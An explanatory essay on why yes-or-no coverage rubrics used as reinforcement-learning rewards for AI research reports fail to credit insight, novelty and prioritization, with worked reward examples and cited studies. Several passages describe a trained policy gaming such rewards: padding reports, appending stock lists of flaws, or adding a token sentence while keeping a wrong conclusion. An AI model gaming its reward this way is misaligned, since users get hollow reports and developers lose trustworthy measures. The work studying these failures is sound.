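# Why coverage-style rubric items miss insight, novelty and judgment in research writing

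## What is a coverage-style rubric item, and how does it become a reward?

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, usually weighted, for scoring a piece of writing. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and AI developers now use them to train and test large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI research assistants. Each criterion is called a rubric item and is usually answered yes or no, such as whether an essay gives the date of a treaty or whether a report cites a clinical trial. Many of the items now used for AI-written research are like these two and check whether the text contains some stated content. The worry is that a report can satisfy every such item and still contain no ideas, or mention its one important finding only on page nine.

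### Why research writing has no answer key

Developers improve language models partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers to a prompt, some procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score is its reward. Scoring is easy to automate in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the final number with the known solution or run the code against a set of tests. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe credits such checks with much of the recent progress in reasoning models because a fixed rule is hard to exploit, but they work only on tasks with a clear answer to check.

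A deep-research report is a long, cited report that an AI system writes after many web searches, and it has no single correct version. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such reports with a quiz question about which material has a certain band gap, where the only correct answer is gallium nitride. Two good reports on the same research question may use different sources and organize them differently. Most developers of open deep-research models nevertheless trained them on short questions with checkable answers, and *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this training does not extend to realistic long reports.

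An older way around the problem is to have people compare pairs of answers and train a second model to predict their preferences. This takes a great many comparisons, and Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that the second model tends to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. A rubric replaces the large question of whether a report is good with smaller questions that a grader can answer. The grader, also called a "judge" or "verifier" in technical papers, is the person or language model that decides whether a text meets each item. In training it is nearly always a language model, because a training run needs far more verdicts than people could supply.

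### From ticks to a reward

The grader's verdicts still have to become one number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that the item holds for the text and 0 if not. Items with positive weights describe things the text should have, and items with negative weights describe faults. The formula adds the absolute weights of the positive items met and the negative items avoided, then divides by the total absolute weight of all items, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

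In an invented example, the policy has written four reports for the prompt "Write a two-page literature report on whether later school start times improve teenagers' grades." The rubric has five items, and "yes" in the table means that the item holds for that report.

| Item | Weight | Report A | Report B | Report C | Report D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States how much longer pupils slept after the change | +5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
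| Names at least three studies that measured grades | +4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mentions the cost of rescheduling school buses | +3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Lists limitations of the studies | +3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Credits a study with a finding it does not contain | −5 | no | yes | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | 17/20 = 0.85 | 15/20 = 0.75 | 14/20 = 0.70 | 10/20 = 0.50 |

Report A earns 5 + 4 + 3 for the positive items it meets and 5 more for avoiding the fault, for a total of 17 out of 20. Suppose report C also contains the observation that grades rose only in schools where many pupils used to miss the first lesson, so better attendance, rather than better sleep, may explain the gain. This observation appears in none of the report's sources and may well be the most useful sentence in any of the four reports, but it adds nothing to the reward because no item covers it.

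Sharma and colleagues and Shao and colleagues instead subtract the weights of any faults and divide by the positive weights alone, which gives reports A to D scores of 0.80, 0.67, 0.60 and 0.33. This never changes the ranking for a single prompt, because each score is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. The rubric score can also be only part of the reward. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training deep-research agents, it makes up 70%. Citation quality accounts for 15%, and format, number of searches and report length for 5% each, with the length portion rising as the report grows, up to a cap.

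Many groups train on these rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a procedure from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then makes answers with a positive difference more probable and answers with a negative difference less probable. Standard versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The four reports above average 0.70, so training pushes the policy towards A (+0.15) and slightly towards B (+0.05), which misreports a source, and away from D (−0.20). Report C is at the average, so training pushes the policy neither towards it nor away from it. Raising the penalty for misreporting from 5 points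 to 7 would lift C above B, but C's observation would still add nothing to its reward.

The first requirement that *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists for a reward under GRPO is that it should vary whenever the sampled answers differ in quality. A rubric reward varies only with the differences its items measure. If two reports differ only in an insight that no item mentions, they get the same reward, so the reward does not train the policy to favor either one.

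### Kinds of rubric and kinds of item

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) borrow three levels of detail from educational assessment.

With a holistic rubric, the grader gives one overall verdict. Gunjal and colleagues used one with no criteria as a baseline, telling the grader only to rate the overall quality of a response from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues treat holistic scoring more as a forerunner of rubrics than as a rubric in the full sense.

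An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately. A common example for deep-research reports is RACE, the scoring framework of the benchmark DeepResearch Bench, whose four dimensions are comprehensiveness, insight or depth, instruction-following and readability. According to *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a language model weights each dimension for the task and writes finer criteria under it, and the grader then scores the report alongside a reference report. RACE does name insight, but it says a report does well on this dimension if it "deeply analyzes causes, impacts, and trends, providing valuable insights", which leaves the grader to decide what an insight is.

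In an atomic rubric, each criterion is a single yes-or-no proposition. The table above is an example. Most rubrics that developers use as rewards are atomic or close to it, although some graders can give partial credit.

Atomic items divide further by what the grader has to look for. A coverage-style item is met when stated content appears in the text. Mahmoud and colleagues, who call such items presence-based, give the example "Lists at least three symptoms of X." An absence-based item is met when a stated fault is missing, such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria." The grader can confirm the three symptoms by finding them in the text, but to rule out fabrication it has to check every relevant claim against something outside the text. Coverage-style items carry 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified.

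The sign of an item's weight does not show whether the item checks for coverage or for a fault. In the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, one item with a negative weight penalizes an answer that fails to mention the dangers of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast. An answer can avoid the penalty only by mentioning those dangers, so this is in effect a coverage-style item.

A whole benchmark can also be coverage-style. ResearchQA pairs 21,400 research questions with about 7.5 rubric items each, most of them drawn from published survey articles, and scores an answer by the share of items it meets. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accurately calls the result a measure of "structured answer completeness". Completeness is valuable in a literature report, and a reader who asked about school start times would be right to complain if the report never mentioned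 sleep.

### Insight, novelty, synthesis and prioritization

Writers on research quality use these four words loosely and often interchangeably. The words need narrower meanings here, and the imaginary report on school start times can illustrate all four.

**Insight** is a true and useful conclusion that the sources support but do not state. Report C's remark about attendance is an insight if it is true. If one of the studies had already drawn that conclusion, repeating it would be good coverage but not insight.

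**Novelty** is difference from what is already known or proposed, whether or not the idea is good. Suppose the report suggests comparing each pupil's grades in morning and afternoon classes, to separate the effect of sleep from the effect of attendance. The suggestion is novel if nobody has proposed it before, which a reader can't tell without checking the existing literature.

**Synthesis** means combining sources to support a conclusion that no single source supports. One study might measure how much extra sleep pupils get when school starts an hour later, and another how grades vary with sleep. Together they support a rough estimate of how the later start affects grades, which neither study contains. Rubric writers provide for synthesis more often than for the other three qualities. Sharma and colleagues have a category of items that ask whether an answer connects its sources "rather than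 merely listing facts". Synthesis often leads to insight, but a careful combination of studies may only confirm what everyone expected, and a sharp reader may find an insight in a single table that its makers missed.

**Prioritization** is deciding what deserves space and weight, and what to leave out. If one study compared schools at random and nine others only surveyed pupils, a well-judged report might spend half its length on the first study and a paragraph on the other nine. It might also leave out school buses, since the question was about grades, but it would lose three points for that under the rubric above.

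### The case for rubrics

People had reason to adopt rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by a group at the data and evaluation company Scale AI, gives the clearest early evidence that they beat the obvious alternative. Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them against a rubric for that prompt, which stronger models had written from a reference answer. Those models were told to write 7 to 20 items per rubric and wrote 7.5 on average.

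Compared with training on the bare 1-to-10 rating, the most important baseline, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench (5,000 clinical conversations scored with physicians' rubrics) and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond (hard multiple-choice science questions). The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but in one way more persuasive, because multiple-choice tests are marked without rubrics. Using the same generic list of items for every prompt worked less well than writing rubrics for each prompt.

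Rubrics also made small graders more useful for training. With a 7-billion-parameter grader, the trained policy scored 26.7% on the medical data when the grader had the rubric and 22.0% when it rated answers without one. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 27.9% and 25.3%. The benefit did not shrink steadily as graders grew, and it almost disappeared with a 14-billion-parameter grader (25.0% against 24.9%). In a separate test, graders of various sizes had to tell clinician-approved answers from deliberately worsened copies, and the rubric improved accuracy at every size. The worsened copies had errors, gaps or muddled explanations, and spotting these is useful but is a different skill from recognizing a good idea.

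The method that did best overall showed the grader the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10, rather than computing a weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. Their main results therefore support holistic scoring with a checklist in view more strongly than they support the formula above. The negative items also seem to have contributed little. In a follow-up that trained on HealthBench prompts, the policy scored 37.2% on held-out conversations both with and without those items. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes are worth penalizing.

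None of these experiments involved long research reports. The best early supporting evidence for those comes from DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model that Shao and colleagues trained with rubrics they revised during training. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on four long-form benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's far more expensive Deep Research. All four benchmarks also use rubrics, so the result shows that training on one set of rubrics improves scores on others. Only DeepResearch Bench has a dimension named for insight. DR Tulu's score on that benchmark rose from 39.0 to 45.4, but the score combines insight with comprehensiveness, instruction-following and readability.

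## How are rubric items written, and what gets left out?

Rubrics for deep-research reports are usually written in roughly the same steps. People or language models draft a list of things a good report should contain, split it into single yes-or-no tests, reword each test so that any grader could apply it, and delete the tests on which graders disagree. Each step solves a real problem for the developers, but also makes it easier to include a fact in the rubric than a judgment about what the facts mean.

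### Drafting the list

Some questions are excluded before anyone writes a rubric item. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, takes its 100 tasks from users' requests. A language model first removed requests that lacked clear, measurable criteria of success, meaning those where several experts would not agree on what counts as a high-quality answer. Domain experts then wrote the rubrics with a language model's help. The average rubric has 39.3 items, of which 20.5 check facts and 8.6 check the breadth and depth of the analysis.

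Sharma and colleagues, whose benchmark has 101 prompts and 2,593 items, give an example of how three people revise an item in turn. The prompt is about whether social media has done society more good or harm. The first version, worth one point, is "Did it talk about different stuff like politics?" The second, worth five points, requires the report to identify "a few key areas" where social media has an impact. The final version, also worth five, requires at least five domains and gives examples such as mental health, politics and the economy.

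This last version is much easier to grade, because graders who disagree about which areas are key can still agree on whether a report covers five. But it drops the word "key", so a report that argued convincingly from the three domains with the largest effects would fail it, though that report would have satisfied the second version. The prompt also changed, from a plain request for a verdict to an instruction to go through society domain by domain, with good and bad effects for each.

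Other developers draft items from existing text. For *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected reports from ten commercial products on each of 104 financial questions and had language models write 14,450 candidate items from them. The items covered insight as well as comprehensiveness, instruction-following and readability. But items written from these reports mostly describe what the reports contain, so a conclusion that all ten products missed is unlikely to become an item.

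Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, go furthest in this direction. They start from a Wikipedia article, such as the one on the temperance movement, and have a language model select links from article to article, to a depth of three links. Every link they keep becomes one item, which tests whether a report covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. This gives about 306 items per question and 44,102 in all. They instruct the item-writing model to frame each item as knowledge that the report should cover, "not as a writing-quality judgment".

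In about 97% of these items, neither of the two subjects is the topic of the question. The scoring reduces this effect, since the ten links closest to the topic carry about 60% of the score for breadth. Huang and colleagues also state that coverage is their main target, so the benchmark measures what they designed it to measure. But if a developer used its score as a reward, a model would be rewarded only for coverage.

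### Making each item checkable

The fullest rules for the next steps are in *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 203 everyday and professional research tasks with 4,014 items. Each item should test one thing, name the entities, units and dates involved, and include the correct fact so that the grader doesn't have to search the web. It should describe the desired behavior in positive terms and avoid vague adjectives. For example, an item should say "The response should distinguish monthly from annual billing" rather than "The response should be accurate and detailed." Annotators put objective items first and keep subjective ones for optional aspects of a task. About 40% of the finished items name a specific value, event or document.

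These rules allow items about reasoning, one of the seven dimensions the rubrics cover. The sample reasoning item, about two fictional subscription plans, requires the response to explain how Plan A's lower fee supports recommending it to someone with a budget of $25 a month. The item's writer has already done the reasoning, and the grader only has to find it in the response.

The same thing would happen to the remark about attendance in the imaginary report on school start times. An expert might first write "doesn't take the sleep explanation for granted." To make the item self-contained, the writer would have to name the alternative: "States that better attendance may explain the rise in grades." That item is fair, but it gives no credit to a report with a different and equally good reason to doubt the sleep explanation. Wang and colleagues anticipate a version of this problem in tasks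 that ask for recommendations. They make items about one particular recommendation optional unless the user asked for it, and score the quality of the comparison separately.

Yes-or-no grading also gives no partial credit, so a promising but half-developed argument scores the same as no argument. Sharma and colleagues compared it with a scheme that allowed half credit. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, model graders and people agreed at 0.72 to 0.76 on yes-or-no verdicts, but only at 0.53 to 0.57 when half credit was possible. This is a strong practical reason to drop half credit, and Huang and colleagues also count a partly satisfied item as a failure.

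Wording also affected agreement in the same experiments. Adding a few examples to an item raised agreement by one to three points, while letting a language model expand the item with more detail lowered agreement by about 20 points.

### Dropping the items that divide graders

Luan and colleagues filtered their 14,450 candidate items twice. Three language models graded all ten reports on every item, and the researchers kept an item only if the three models agreed on every report. That left 3,687 items, about a quarter. They then removed 1,087 items that did not distinguish between the products, 1,056 of them because every report passed, which left 2,600.

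The first filter probably removes a larger share of insight items than of any other kind. When a single model graded the same reports three times, its verdicts changed in 10.0% of cases for insight items and 6.9% for instruction-following items. This difference compounds because an item must get consistent verdicts on all ten reports to pass. If changes of verdict were independent from one report to the next, about 35% of insight items would pass, against 49% of instruction-following items. Real disagreements tend to cluster on the same items, so these percentages only illustrate how a small difference can grow. Luan and colleagues do not report how many insight items survived.

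When model graders disagree about a rubric item, the item is often badly worded, so it is useful to filter out such items. But the filter also removes some good ones. In a check against three financial analysts with about ten years' experience each, the model graders split on 616 verdicts, and the analysts were unanimous on 245 of those. Luan and colleagues accept the loss because they prefer a small, dependable set of items to a larger, noisier one.

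*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from educational testing. Reliability is whether repeated grading gives the same result, and content validity is whether the items represent what the rubric is supposed to measure. Reliability is necessary for content validity but does not guarantee it. The paper lists nine ways a rubric can fail, including subjective language, which harms reliability, and missing criteria, which harm validity. Deleting a subjective item about insight therefore removes the subjective language but leaves a criterion missing, unless someone writes a better item to replace it.

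Developers also favor facts on which sources agree. Wang and colleagues' annotators check factual items against authoritative sources, and the model that writes items for Huang and colleagues may use only what the linked Wikipedia articles support. This keeps errors out of the rubric, but it also ties the rubric to the accepted account. The grader in the Wikipedia benchmark must give zero when a report's central claim contradicts an item, so a report that rightly disputed the accepted account would lose credit that a report repeating it would earn.

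### What the finished rubrics contain

Experts do include some of the harder qualities in the rubrics they write. Sharma and colleagues used no model-written items and sorted their experts' items into six categories.

| Category | What an item tests, for example | Share of all items | Share of a task's failed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit requirements | Mentions side effects when explaining a treatment | 39.4% | 45–49% |
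| Explicit requirements | Makes the recommendation that the prompt requested | 27.7% | 24–29% |
| Synthesis | Identifies trends across several studies | 15.8% | 25–29% |
| Communication quality | Suits the structure and tone to the audience | 7.8% | 13–20% |
| Instruction-following | Leaves out a topic that the user excluded | 5.8% | 13–21% |
| References | Cites key papers and links claims to them | 3.5% | 12–17% |

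Three commercial systems from 2025 were tested. With half credit allowed, Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7% overall, OpenAI Deep Research 66.4% and Perplexity Deep Research 56.6%. The last column of the table, which covers all three systems and both grading schemes, shows each category's average share of the failures in a task, not its score. Because each average counts only tasks that had items in that category, the column adds up to more than 100% and makes rare categories look worse than they are. Implicit requirements clearly account for the largest share of the failures. It is harder to tell whether systems failed synthesis items unusually often.

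Sharma and colleagues define "implicit requirements" as points that a well-informed person would expect even though the prompt does not ask for them. This mostly means coverage of topics that the user forgot to mention. Synthesis items come closer to insight, but they make up less than a sixth of the total. Model graders and people also disagreed on synthesis items somewhat more often than on most other kinds, after allowing for the size of each category, so a filter for unanimity would probably reduce their share further.

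Longer reports from Gemini and OpenAI also tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.28. Sharma and colleagues think this is mainly because longer reports cover more items. The correlation was weaker for Perplexity's much shorter reports and could have been chance.

A rubric can express priorities directly only through its weights, and experts do not always set them well. Aich and colleagues examined 48 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks and found that 10 gave more weight to the less essential items. A language model playing five expert roles decided which items were essential, so this is weak evidence about what real experts would say. None of the tasks came from a benchmark of deep-research reports.

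### The rules that models miss

Many developers let language models write the items because expert time is expensive. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this reduces accuracy in judging answers. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers to requests in general chat, coding, science and similar areas, each with a known human preference. Annotators wrote a short rubric for each request without seeing the answers. Language models then picked the better answer in each pair using either their own rubric or the human one.

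All seven models picked the preferred answer more often with human-written rubrics than with their own, by 22 to 28 percentage points. DeepSeek-v3.2 went from 57.8% with its own rubrics to 84.9% with the human ones, and GPT-5.1 went from 54.6% to 82.9%. Generating more rubrics did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four of its own rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash, by contrast, improved from 75.4% to 85.3% as the number of human-written items rose from two to eight.

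Zhang and colleagues examined five automatic methods, which recovered only 26% to 54% of the human items. Between 54% and 76% of the items the methods generated matched nothing on the human list. The researchers call these hallucinations, which is a little harsh, since a sensible item that the annotators overlooked would also count as one.

One request was for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to the format of another database, MongoDB, and "handle all the cases". No program can realistically do this, so the human rubric required the answer to say so and to state which cases it would cover. The model wrote its rubric as if the demand could be met, and required particular programming libraries and design patterns. That rubric led the grader to reject the honest, limited answer and accept one that falsely claimed to be complete. Another user asked what savings of 120,000 would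 come to after 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded a correct calculation from an invented one.

In both cases, the user had not stated the most important requirement, and the obvious checklist left it out. The same can happen with a research report when the available studies cannot answer the question and the most useful thing the report can do is explain why. Zhang and colleagues did not test research reports, so the size of the gap there is unknown. Their results do show that a person can express some of this judgment about what matters in plain yes-or-no items. A senior reviewer had filtered the human rubrics in much the same way as those above, keeping only items on which annotators agreed and removing subjective ones. Zhang and colleagues concede that this approach puts verifiability ahead of nuance and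 may suit highly subjective tasks less well.

### The case for objective items

Objective items give developers three benefits, and the first is higher agreement between graders. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The analysts who graded the unfiltered financial items averaged 0.62, the experts who graded the mostly objective items of Wang and colleagues reached 0.72, and annotators reached 0.84 on the pure coverage items of Huang and colleagues. The tasks and graders differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but agreement was higher for the more objective items, as the item writers would expect.

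People can also audit objective items. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a user wanted papers on winter wheat and the report listed one with "spring wheat" in its title. The grader marked the relevant item as failed, and anyone who reads the title can confirm that this was right. A reader couldn't check a bare rating of 6 out of 10 for insight in the same way.

The third benefit is protection against graders' favoritism towards polished writing or towards products from their own company. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose correctly in 84.9% of all pairs with human rubrics but in only 38.8% without any rubric, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Luan and colleagues checked whether models favored products from their own company. When they removed the Gemini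 grader and selected the items again, Gemini's product stayed in third place. When they removed the GPT grader, ChatGPT fell one place, behind a product it had nearly tied with.

These are good reasons to keep objective items but weaker reasons to drop the others, because studies that validate finished rubrics seldom check what was left out. Wang and colleagues' rankings of seven systems correlated closely with human rankings (0.89), but the human rankers' instructions listed accuracy, completeness and formatting but not insight. The correlation therefore cannot show whether the rubrics capture insight.

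Huang and colleagues had three experts rate 72 reports for breadth, depth and overall quality. A simple count of the items each report covered correlated at 0.60 with the overall ratings. The correlation rose to 0.83 when the score also accounted for how the items were connected, with extra credit for following a chain of related facts. So even when items test only coverage, a simple count misses much of what experts value in a report.

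## Why are insight, novelty and prioritization hard to state as items?

Adding items for insight would probably only partly fix rubrics that leave it out, for four reasons. First, a rubric writer can only write an item for a particular insight they have already had. Second, the value of an argument depends on how its parts fit together. Third, novelty depends on what other people have written. Fourth, a list of things to include gives no credit for leaving something out. More careful rubric writing would solve some of these problems, but not all of them.

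### Naming an insight in advance

A coverage-style item can only name content that its writer has thought of. A report therefore gets credit for matching an idea the item's writer had, but none for an equally good idea that the item's writer missed.

Such an item can test reasoning, just as an exam question with a known solution can. A model that has never seen the rubric may reach the conclusion about attendance from sources that do not state it. But the item tests recall if its writer took the conclusion from a published article that the model can find. Training also turns it into a test of recall, because the policy may see the same prompt many times and earn the points each time by repeating one conclusion.

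The missed idea is a harder problem. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, describes university teachers who sometimes find an essay outstanding because of a quality missing from the published criteria. The marker is not allowed to count that quality, because publishing the criteria amounts to a promise that nothing else will affect the grade. Longer lists help only a little. Sadler mentions a collection of more than 50 criteria for written work that is still incomplete, and the rubrics teachers use tend to have only 6 to 12.

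The promise to students does not apply to AI developers, since a language model is not owed fair notice of how it will be graded. Developers can read a batch of reports, notice a good idea and add a rubric item for it, and some do revise their rubrics during training. But a person or a model must first recognize, without the help of a rubric item, that the idea is good.

In educational testing, an assessment can be too narrow and leave out important parts of what it is supposed to measure. Messick called this defect construct underrepresentation in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). The opposite defect is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores depend on something else, such as clues that let people answer a question without the skill being tested. A rubric for research reports can have both defects if it ignores unexpected insights and gives points for padding. Messick considered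 both to be present in every assessment, so a rubric should be judged by how much they distort its scores.

An item can credit ideas that nobody foresaw if it describes the insight without naming it, such as "Draws a useful conclusion that the sources support but do not state." However, the grader then has to decide what is useful and what the sources support, so the item loses much of the objectivity that made yes-or-no items attractive.

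### What one missing item costs

Suppose a rubric for a report on school start times has 20 items of equal weight. Report A meets 17 of them. Report B meets only 10, but it points out that the schools in the main studies adopted a more generous grading scale in the same year that they changed their start times. Grades would probably have risen anyway, so the studies show very little about the effect of start times. No rubric item covers this point. Someone deciding whether to change a school's timetable should prefer report B, but the rubric gives A 0.85 and B 0.50.

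Now add an item, "States that the grading scale changed in the same year," with weight $w$. The total weight becomes $20 + w$, and B overtakes A only if

$$\frac{10 + w}{20 + w} > \frac{17}{20 + w}, \quad \text{that is, if } w > 7.$$

The last column of the table is for report A+, which is report A with one extra sentence mentioning the new grading scale. A+ still presents the rise in grades as proof that starting later works.

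| Weight of the new item | Report A | Report B | Report A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such item | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

At a weight of 7, the new item makes up 26% of the total, while every other item makes up less than 4%. A rubric writer who hasn't noticed the flaw has no reason to include the item, let alone weight it so heavily.

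Even a large enough weight does not make training favor reports like B. Suppose the policy writes A, B and A+ for the same prompt and $w$ is 10. The average reward is 0.71. A+ scores 0.19 above that average, while B scores 0.04 below it and A scores 0.14 below it, so GRPO pushes the policy towards A+ and away from both A and B. The policy learns to keep the 17 items and add the sentence, although the sentence should have changed the report's conclusion.

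A better item would fix part of this. A+ would not earn the points for "Concludes that the main studies cannot show whether later starts raise grades, because the grading scale changed." But the policy would still be learning an answer to one prompt. If the rubrics for many other prompts contained similar items, the policy might learn to check how each study measured its results, which would be an improvement, or it might learn to end every report with a stock list of possible flaws. The stock list is the easier way to earn the points if wrong guesses are not penalized. Penalizing reports for alleging flaws that the studies do not have would discourage this, but the grader would then have to check each allegation against the studies.

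### Parts that matter together

The points for the flaw are also misleading because the flaw changes how much the other items matter. A detailed account of the grade gains is nearly useless if the studies are unsound, but the rubric gives it the same credit as if they were sound.

According to Sadler, university markers often find work that is brilliant overall without being outstanding on each criterion, and work that does well on every criterion but is mediocre overall. Many then adjust the scores for the separate criteria until the total agrees with their overall opinion. A program that adds up a language model's verdicts doesn't make this adjustment. Sadler gathered these observations from conversations with academics, so they show that markers recognize the experience but not how common it is.

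Sadler also proposes a demanding test for any set of criteria. Nobody should be able to find or invent outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but not good. Report B is outstanding but scores badly, so the 20-item rubric fails the test. Developers could test their own rubrics by asking experts to write such counterexamples.

In *Creative Quality Alignment*, Zou and Xu (2026) state the objection mathematically for creative writing. In a story, a character's psychology affects which events are plausible, and the events affect which tone is right. A weighted sum of separate scores leaves out these interactions, whatever the weights. Zou and Xu say that an elaborate itemized scheme of their own failed for this reason. A plain sum assumes that the value of meeting one item does not depend on whether the text meets another. Zou and Xu describe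 this assumption as statistical independence between dimensions, which is not quite right, because two items that usually occur together can still be worth adding up.

Suppose two findings are worth 1 point each alone but 5 points together, because one explains the other. Weights on the two findings can't produce all three values, so the rubric needs a third item, "Uses the first finding to explain the second," worth 3 points. Rubric writers could represent any way of valuing combinations of yes-or-no items by adding enough items like this one, but twenty items form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes. Writers have to choose the few that matter, which again requires them to foresee what a good report will contain.

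Developers can also change the scoring rule. Messick argued that a test should combine its parts the way they combine in the skill itself. He contrasted the usual total score, which lets strength in one area compensate for weakness in another, with rules that set a minimum for each. In the example above, a developer could cap the score at 0.4 for any report that overlooks the change of grading scale, and B would then beat A without any item having a large weight. Chen and colleagues cite a more general method, GEAR, which accounts for items that are prerequisites for others. They explain that ignoring these dependencies gives reports credit they have not earned.

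There is some evidence that connections matter in practice. The Wikipedia-based benchmark of Huang and colleagues agreed better with experts when it gave extra credit for following chains of related facts. Chen and colleagues found a much larger gap between methods on the legal benchmark JudgmentBench, where rubric scores correlated at only 0.150 with the quality ranking of the answers, compared with 0.908 for pairwise comparison. This result does not isolate the effect of adding up separate items, because poorly chosen items or mistaken verdicts could also produce the gap.

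### Novelty is not in the text

Two reports with identical text can differ in novelty if they were written at different times. Suppose both suggest comparing each pupil's grades in morning and afternoon classes, but one was written a year before anyone published that idea and the other a year after. A grader who sees only the text must give both reports the same verdict on any rubric item, however well the item is worded.

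The grader therefore needs access to the literature. A grader that can search it could apply the yes-or-no item "Proposes a study that nobody has proposed before." The verdict would be less reliable than most, because a failed search does not prove that an idea is new, and it would go out of date. It would be easier to skip the search and ask whether the report explains how its proposal differs from earlier work. But that is a coverage-style item, and a report can satisfy it by confidently presenting an old idea as new.

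A grader still can't find out what other reports propose by searching the literature. If the policy writes 16 reports for one prompt and all of them suggest the same comparison of morning and afternoon classes, each earns full credit for novelty. Their rewards on that item are equal, so under GRPO the item doesn't push the policy towards a different idea. Every user who asks the question may then receive the same suggestion. To reward variety, the grader or the scoring program has to compare several reports.

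### Leaving things out

Prioritization raises a different problem, which follows directly from the arithmetic. If every item is coverage-style with a positive weight, then adding a passage to a report can make it meet more items but cannot make it stop meeting any. In symbols, if $y'$ is the report $y$ with extra material, then $g_k(y') \geq g_k(y)$ for every item $k$, so

$$\sum_k w_k\, g_k(y') \geq \sum_k w_k\, g_k(y).$$

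A report that leaves out a minor point can never score higher than the same report with the point included.

This proof assumes a consistent grader. A new passage may contradict an earlier one, and a grader may overlook something in a very long report. Items that require something to be absent, such as false claims, also change the result, because any added claim might be false. But such items carried little of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified.

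The policy usually has no access to the rubric, which strengthens the incentive to pad. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rubric has a 3-point item about school buses. If length isn't penalized, adding a paragraph about buses raises the expected score by 0.15 points. The same is true of any other topic that might be on the rubric.

Penalizing length changes this. If the rubric deducts half a point per paragraph, the paragraph on buses is no longer worth writing, but one with a 60% chance of earning 4 points still is. A strict word limit works similarly, since a paragraph on buses takes the place of something more valuable. Developers can also give negative weights to digressions, either one by one, which requires them to foresee each one, or with a general item such as "Contains material that does not bear on the question."

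These measures reward brevity, but the resulting priorities are only as good as the rubric's weights. If the rubric gives each of ten survey studies the same weight as one randomized experiment, a word limit will not lead the policy to give the experiment the extra space it deserves. Items can partly correct this, for example by requiring the report to discuss the strongest study first. Prioritization is therefore the easiest of the three qualities to put into a rubric, if the rubric's writer knows what the priorities should be.

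### The economics of unmeasured work

Unmeasured qualities earn nothing, and economists have explained how rewarding other qualities can also reduce them. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employees receive a fixed wage even when their employers could measure some of their output. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills on the test.

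In the model, a teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills and $t_2$ into higher-order thinking, at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$. The school can measure only the first, with some random error, and pays a bonus of $\alpha$ per unit of measured result. The teacher increases each kind of effort until another unit costs as much as it pays:

$$C_1 = \alpha, \qquad C_2 = 0.$$

Subscripts stand for derivatives, so $C_1$ is the cost of a little more effort on basic skills. $C_2$ equals zero because thinking skills earn no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some of them anyway, because people enjoy their work up to a point. Differentiating the two conditions shows what happens to the unmeasured effort when the bonus rises:

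$$\frac{dt_2}{d\alpha} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2}.$$

The denominator is positive for the kind of cost function they use. If $C_{12}$ is positive, meaning that work on one task makes work on the other more tiring, a higher bonus reduces effort on thinking skills.

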